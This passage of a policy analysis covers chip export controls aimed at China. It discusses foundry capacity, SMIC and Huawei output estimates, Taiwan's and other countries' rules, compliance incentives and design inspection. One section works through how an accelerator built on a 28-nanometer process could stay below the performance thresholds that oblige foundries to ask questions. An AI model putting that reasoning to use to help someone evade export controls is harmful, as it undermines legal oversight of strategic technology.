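| Company | Plants for these chips | Most advanced process | Reason to follow US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Mainly Taiwan, also the US and China | 2 nm | Strong |
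| Samsung | South Korea and the US | 2 nm | Strong |
| Intel | US, Ireland and Israel | 18A, a 2 nm-class process | Strong |
| GlobalFoundries | US | 12 nm | Strong |
| UMC | Taiwan | 14 nm | Strong |
| SMIC | China | 7 nm, third generation | Weak |
| Hua Hong | China | 7 nm, reportedly in small volume | Weak |

Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy government backing, plans to join them with a 2-nanometer process in 2027. The Hua Hong entry is based on a Reuters report. Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* relays the claim that the company may be producing several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

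Recent figures for world capacity cover only 7 nanometers and below. The industry association SEMI forecast in June 2025 that this capacity would grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to more than 1 million in 2026, according to SemiMedia (2025). For the wider range that the US presumption covers, the research firm TrendForce estimated that Taiwan had 68 percent of capacity in 2023, the United States 12 percent, South Korea 11 percent and China 8 percent, according to Business Wire. These shares are by plant location, so China's includes TSMC's Nanjing plant, which follows US rules. TrendForce has since forecast that Taiwan's share will fall to about 55 percent by 2030 as US plants expand, SemiMedia reported.

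Outside China, then, BIS has to deal with only five established companies, and all of them depend on US equipment and software.

### SMIC and Huawei

The threat of US penalties, which makes TSMC careful, would do little to deter SMIC. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020 and has restricted its equipment purchases since, so the company has already suffered much of the punishment that TSMC fears. It would also lose few customers by ignoring US rules. Chinese customers provided 90.8 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and US customers 7.8 percent, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. Refusing an order to comply with US sanctions could also expose SMIC to lawsuits, because a 2021 Chinese law lets companies sue anyone who carries out foreign sanctions against them.

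Huawei may eventually stop needing an outside foundry. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) describe plants that they believe Huawei owns and operates. If those plants made its accelerators, Huawei would be its own foundry, so there would be no outside customer to screen.

Estimates of China's advanced output vary widely. Patel and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometers and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Nikkei's sources put the whole country's total at fewer than 20,000 wafers, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. The two estimates may differ partly because one counts capacity and the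 other output. China's share of SEMI's world forecast would be between 2 and 6 percent.

Yield, the proportion of dies that work, is just as uncertain. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* cites a forecast of 30 percent for SMIC's AI chips by the end of 2025, taken from a snippet of a bank report posted on social media. The think tank CSIS had earlier reported about 20 percent for fully working chips, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Tom's Hardware gives one in five for the accelerators that SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese designer. None of these figures covers SMIC's newest process.

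The research institute Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 processors would have the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of the computing power Nvidia will ship. About 1.07 million are from the new Ascend 950 series, whose compute dies come from SMIC. The rest are older 910Cs, which may contain the last of the TSMC dies.

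Huawei appears to need only a small share of SMIC's capacity. Each Ascend 950 contains two compute dies of about 400 square millimeters, and roughly 143 of these dies fit on a wafer. If 30 percent of them work, a wafer yields enough for about 21 processors, so making 1.07 million processors a year would take about 50,000 wafers, or 4,200 a month. That is 7 percent of SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's 2026 capacity and about a fifth of the upper limit implied by Nikkei's sources. The real need may be smaller, because the 30 percent figure is for an older, larger die, and larger dies are more likely to contain a defect.

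### What SMIC's output does to the value of screening

Memory, rather than compute dies, now limits Huawei's production. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of the 2026 processors will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that Huawei designed a version of the Ascend 950 around slower memory because it could not get enough. Another case like Sophgo's would therefore help Huawei less than the first one did. In 2023 SMIC was struggling to start production, and Huawei relied on millions of dies from TSMC. Today Huawei could have trouble finding memory to package with such dies, so for now checks on who buys HBM probably matter more than checks on who orders compute dies.

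That could change within a few years. SMIC's newest process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compares its density to that of TSMC's N6, a refinement of the 7-nanometer generation. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly, and Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to widen from 2.7 times in 2026 to about 9 times in 2028. By then, access to TSMC's 3-nanometer process would be worth far more to Huawei than extra wafers from SMIC.

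Chips other than accelerators matter too. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has had a server processor made on TSMC's 5-nanometer process, and that it orders network switches there through shell companies. They have not published proof, and TSMC has tightened its customer checks since they wrote. But their argument doesn't depend on those orders, because any chip that Huawei can get from TSMC frees capacity at SMIC for accelerators.

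*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes manufacturing as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. SMIC used 93.7 percent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised prices, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand*. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* attributes much of this to US export controls, which gave SMIC customers who could not use other foundries.

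### Accelerators on older processes

The US presumption does not apply to planar processes such as 28 nanometers. A chip made on such a process can still be controlled if its total processing performance (TPP) reaches 4,800, but the foundry does not have to assume that it does. The performance-density test does not apply to these chips.

Google's first tensor processing unit, which the company described in 2017, gives an idea of what a designer could do there. TSMC made it at 28 nanometers. It performs 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of at most 331 square millimeters, and its power limit is 75 watts. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion such operations on 814 square millimeters, at up to 700 watts. To match it:

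- Chips: 1,979 ÷ 92 = 21.5
- Area: 21.5 × 331 = about 7,100 square millimeters, nearly nine times the H100's
- Power: 21.5 × 75 = about 1,600 watts, a little over twice the H100's

The extra power is affordable. Running constantly, the 21.5 chips would use about 8,000 kilowatt-hours a year more than the H100. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost around $640 a year, while an H100 costs about $30,000.

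However, the comparison makes the older process look better than it is. Google's chip was built to run trained models and uses whole-number arithmetic, which takes less energy than the floating-point arithmetic common in training. The H100's 700 watts also include its memory. Together, the 21.5 chips could read about 730 gigabytes per second from memory, less than a quarter of what an H100 can. The designer would need HBM to close that gap, and would then face the memory shortage too. A cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would need more than 2 million of these chips, all of which would have to exchange data.

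The performance of such a chip would not require any foundry to ask about it. Google's chip has a TPP of 92 × 8 = 736, and the same design enlarged to the biggest printable die would reach about 1,900. Google used only about a quarter of the die for multipliers, so a designer could reach a considerably higher TPP by replacing some of the on-chip memory with more multipliers.

Extending the presumption to 28-nanometer processes would make little sense. Foundries use them for huge numbers of chips in cars, appliances and industrial equipment, and a designer refused in Taiwan could have the chip made in Shanghai. TrendForce expected China's share of world capacity at 28 nanometers and older to rise from 33 percent in 2024 to 45 percent in 2027. Asking questions about unusually large orders, or about any 28-nanometer die with an HBM interface, would be much less burdensome.

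### Taiwan's own rules

American law, not Taiwanese law, imposes most of the restrictions on what TSMC may ship to China. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act lets the economics ministry list goods that need a permit for export to certain destinations. For China, the list covers only 12 kinds of equipment used to make wafers. It does not cover chips, and the law sets no matching criminal penalty, the public broadcaster PTS reported from a legislative hearing on 2 November 2026. In 2025 Taiwan also restricted exports to Huawei and SMIC by name, but this does not stop a front company until Taiwan names it too.

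The government plans to close the gap. On 12 October 2026 the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told Bloomberg that Taiwan would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to its controlled goods and make it a crime to send them to China without permission. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*, he linked the change to commitments in a trade agreement that Taiwan signed with the United States in 2026, but gave no starting date. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the ministry wants to align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule, on which BIS bases its claim over chips made abroad.

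A harsher bill proposed by ruling-party lawmakers would set a prison sentence of up to ten years and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million, and would cover goods that reach China through a third country, UDN reported. The ministry would also publish a list of companies and people that China controls or that help it evade the rules. The list could include front companies, but only after the ministry had identified them.

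At the hearing, Ching-Fu Lin, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, said that Taiwan's list has no equivalent of 3A090 and that fines should depend on the value of the goods, according to UDN. The proposed fine of NT$10 million, about $300,000, is less than a tenth of one percent of the $500 million that SemiAnalysis estimated for the Sophgo wafers, which supports his point about fines. Prison terms would worry managers more than a fine of that size. Liu Meng-chun, an economist at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, doubted that Taiwan could fully enforce the controls in such a global industry and expected them to target high-end chips and particular uses, the Singaporean newspaper Zaobao reported.

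Taiwanese controls would still help with enforcement, because prosecutors in Taiwan could search offices and question employees there, while BIS depends heavily on a foreign company's cooperation. But a Taiwanese version of 3A090 would need a performance threshold, and TSMC would have as much trouble checking chips against it as it has with the American one.

Taiwan also has reasons for caution. According to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align* (2026), stricter controls could draw a rebuke from Beijing. A Taiwanese researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) recommended that Taiwan do its own review of companies the US listed before 2022 instead of automatically adopting every American listing.

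### South Korea and other governments

South Korea requires permits for goods on control lists that largely follow international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Arrangement's members, which include Russia, add items only by consensus, so it is unlikely to set a threshold for AI chips. Samsung's foundry therefore has to pay attention mainly to US law.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung's memory business sent 7 million stacks of HBM to China in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and the date companies had to comply. Those sales were apparently legal, and they provided much of the memory that Huawei has used since. For this reason, Patel and colleagues consider South Korea's cooperation essential.

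Japan and the Netherlands control some chipmaking equipment, but according to Patel and colleagues they often follow new US restrictions about six months late or not at all. Singapore has no law like the US chip controls, and its prosecutors have charged suspected chip smugglers with fraud instead. Malaysia, a major packaging center, began requiring permits in July 2025 for exports of powerful AI chips of US origin. That wording might not cover a die that a Taiwanese foundry made for a designer in Singapore.

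### What a foundry loses by refusing an order

The Sophgo order shows why fines alone may not make a foundry careful. TSMC kept about 56 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2024 after manufacturing costs, so $500 million of wafers would have earned it roughly $280 million. The maximum US fine would be $1 billion. A foundry that cared only about money and expected the maximum fine if caught would lose money on average only if the chance of being caught were above 28 percent. If it expected a fine in the same proportion to sales as Seagate's, about $136 million, it would profit even if it were certain to be caught.

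TSMC could lose much more than a fine, since North American customers provide about 70 percent of its revenue and its plants cannot run without US equipment. Those risks are enough to make it refuse an order it knows to be illegal. It has less reason to spend money investigating an order that only looks odd, because BIS is unlikely to cut off the world's most important foundry for failing to question a customer.

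The cost of refusing a customer also depends on how busy the foundry is. In 2023, when Sophgo was placing orders, demand for TSMC's 7-nanometer process had fallen, and a large new customer would have filled idle machines. In late 2026 advanced capacity is scarce, and TSMC can sell a refused customer's place to someone else. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe shortage of foundry capacity in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028, according to Global Times. When the shortage ends, foundries will have a stronger financial reason to accept customers they would now refuse.

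The November 2026 rule affects large customers. Exame (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit Kunlun, and that TSMC makes processors used in phones from Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. The FT expected Washington to license the phone chips, so the foundries may lose little of that business. Samsung has more to lose from refusing AI designers, because it has struggled to win large customers from TSMC.

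A weaker foundry has more reason to accept a doubtful customer, and it may not know that a competitor has already refused that customer. Banks in many countries must report suspicious transactions to a government agency, which can connect reports from different banks. BIS could ask foundries to report refused orders in the same way. This would cost little and make it harder for a front company to try one foundry after another.

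### Who should do the inspecting

| Inspector | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The foundry | Already has the layout and knows the process | Loses revenue when it rejects a design |
| The foundry's government | Can demand records and prosecute | May have a financial interest in the foundry |
| An independent company or institute | No direct interest in the order | Needs access, rare expertise and someone to pay for it |
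| An international body | The only one China might accept | Needs an agreement between rivals |

Whoever is in charge, the foundry will have to do most of the work, since it already holds the layouts. The difficulty is making sure it does that work honestly. Governments are obvious supervisors, but they aren't neutral. Taiwan's government owns about 6 percent of TSMC through a development fund, and the US government owns shares in Intel.

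An independent auditor could reduce the conflict of interest by repeating some of the foundry's inspections on site. The auditor would need to examine designs that the foundry passed as well as those it flagged, since a foundry that wanted to keep a customer would pass the chip. Very large dies at advanced nodes are rare enough that the auditor could probably check every one. The government, not the foundry, should choose the auditor, and a levy on advanced wafers could cover the cost.

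None of these arrangements would cover SMIC. Some researchers have proposed international inspectors for chip designs, and China might admit them to its plants if Chinese inspectors could visit TSMC and Intel on the same terms. China would have no reason to admit them just to help the United States enforce export controls against Chinese companies. International inspection makes sense only if both countries have agreed to limit something, such as the number of accelerators each produces or the size of the models they train, and each wants proof that the other is complying.
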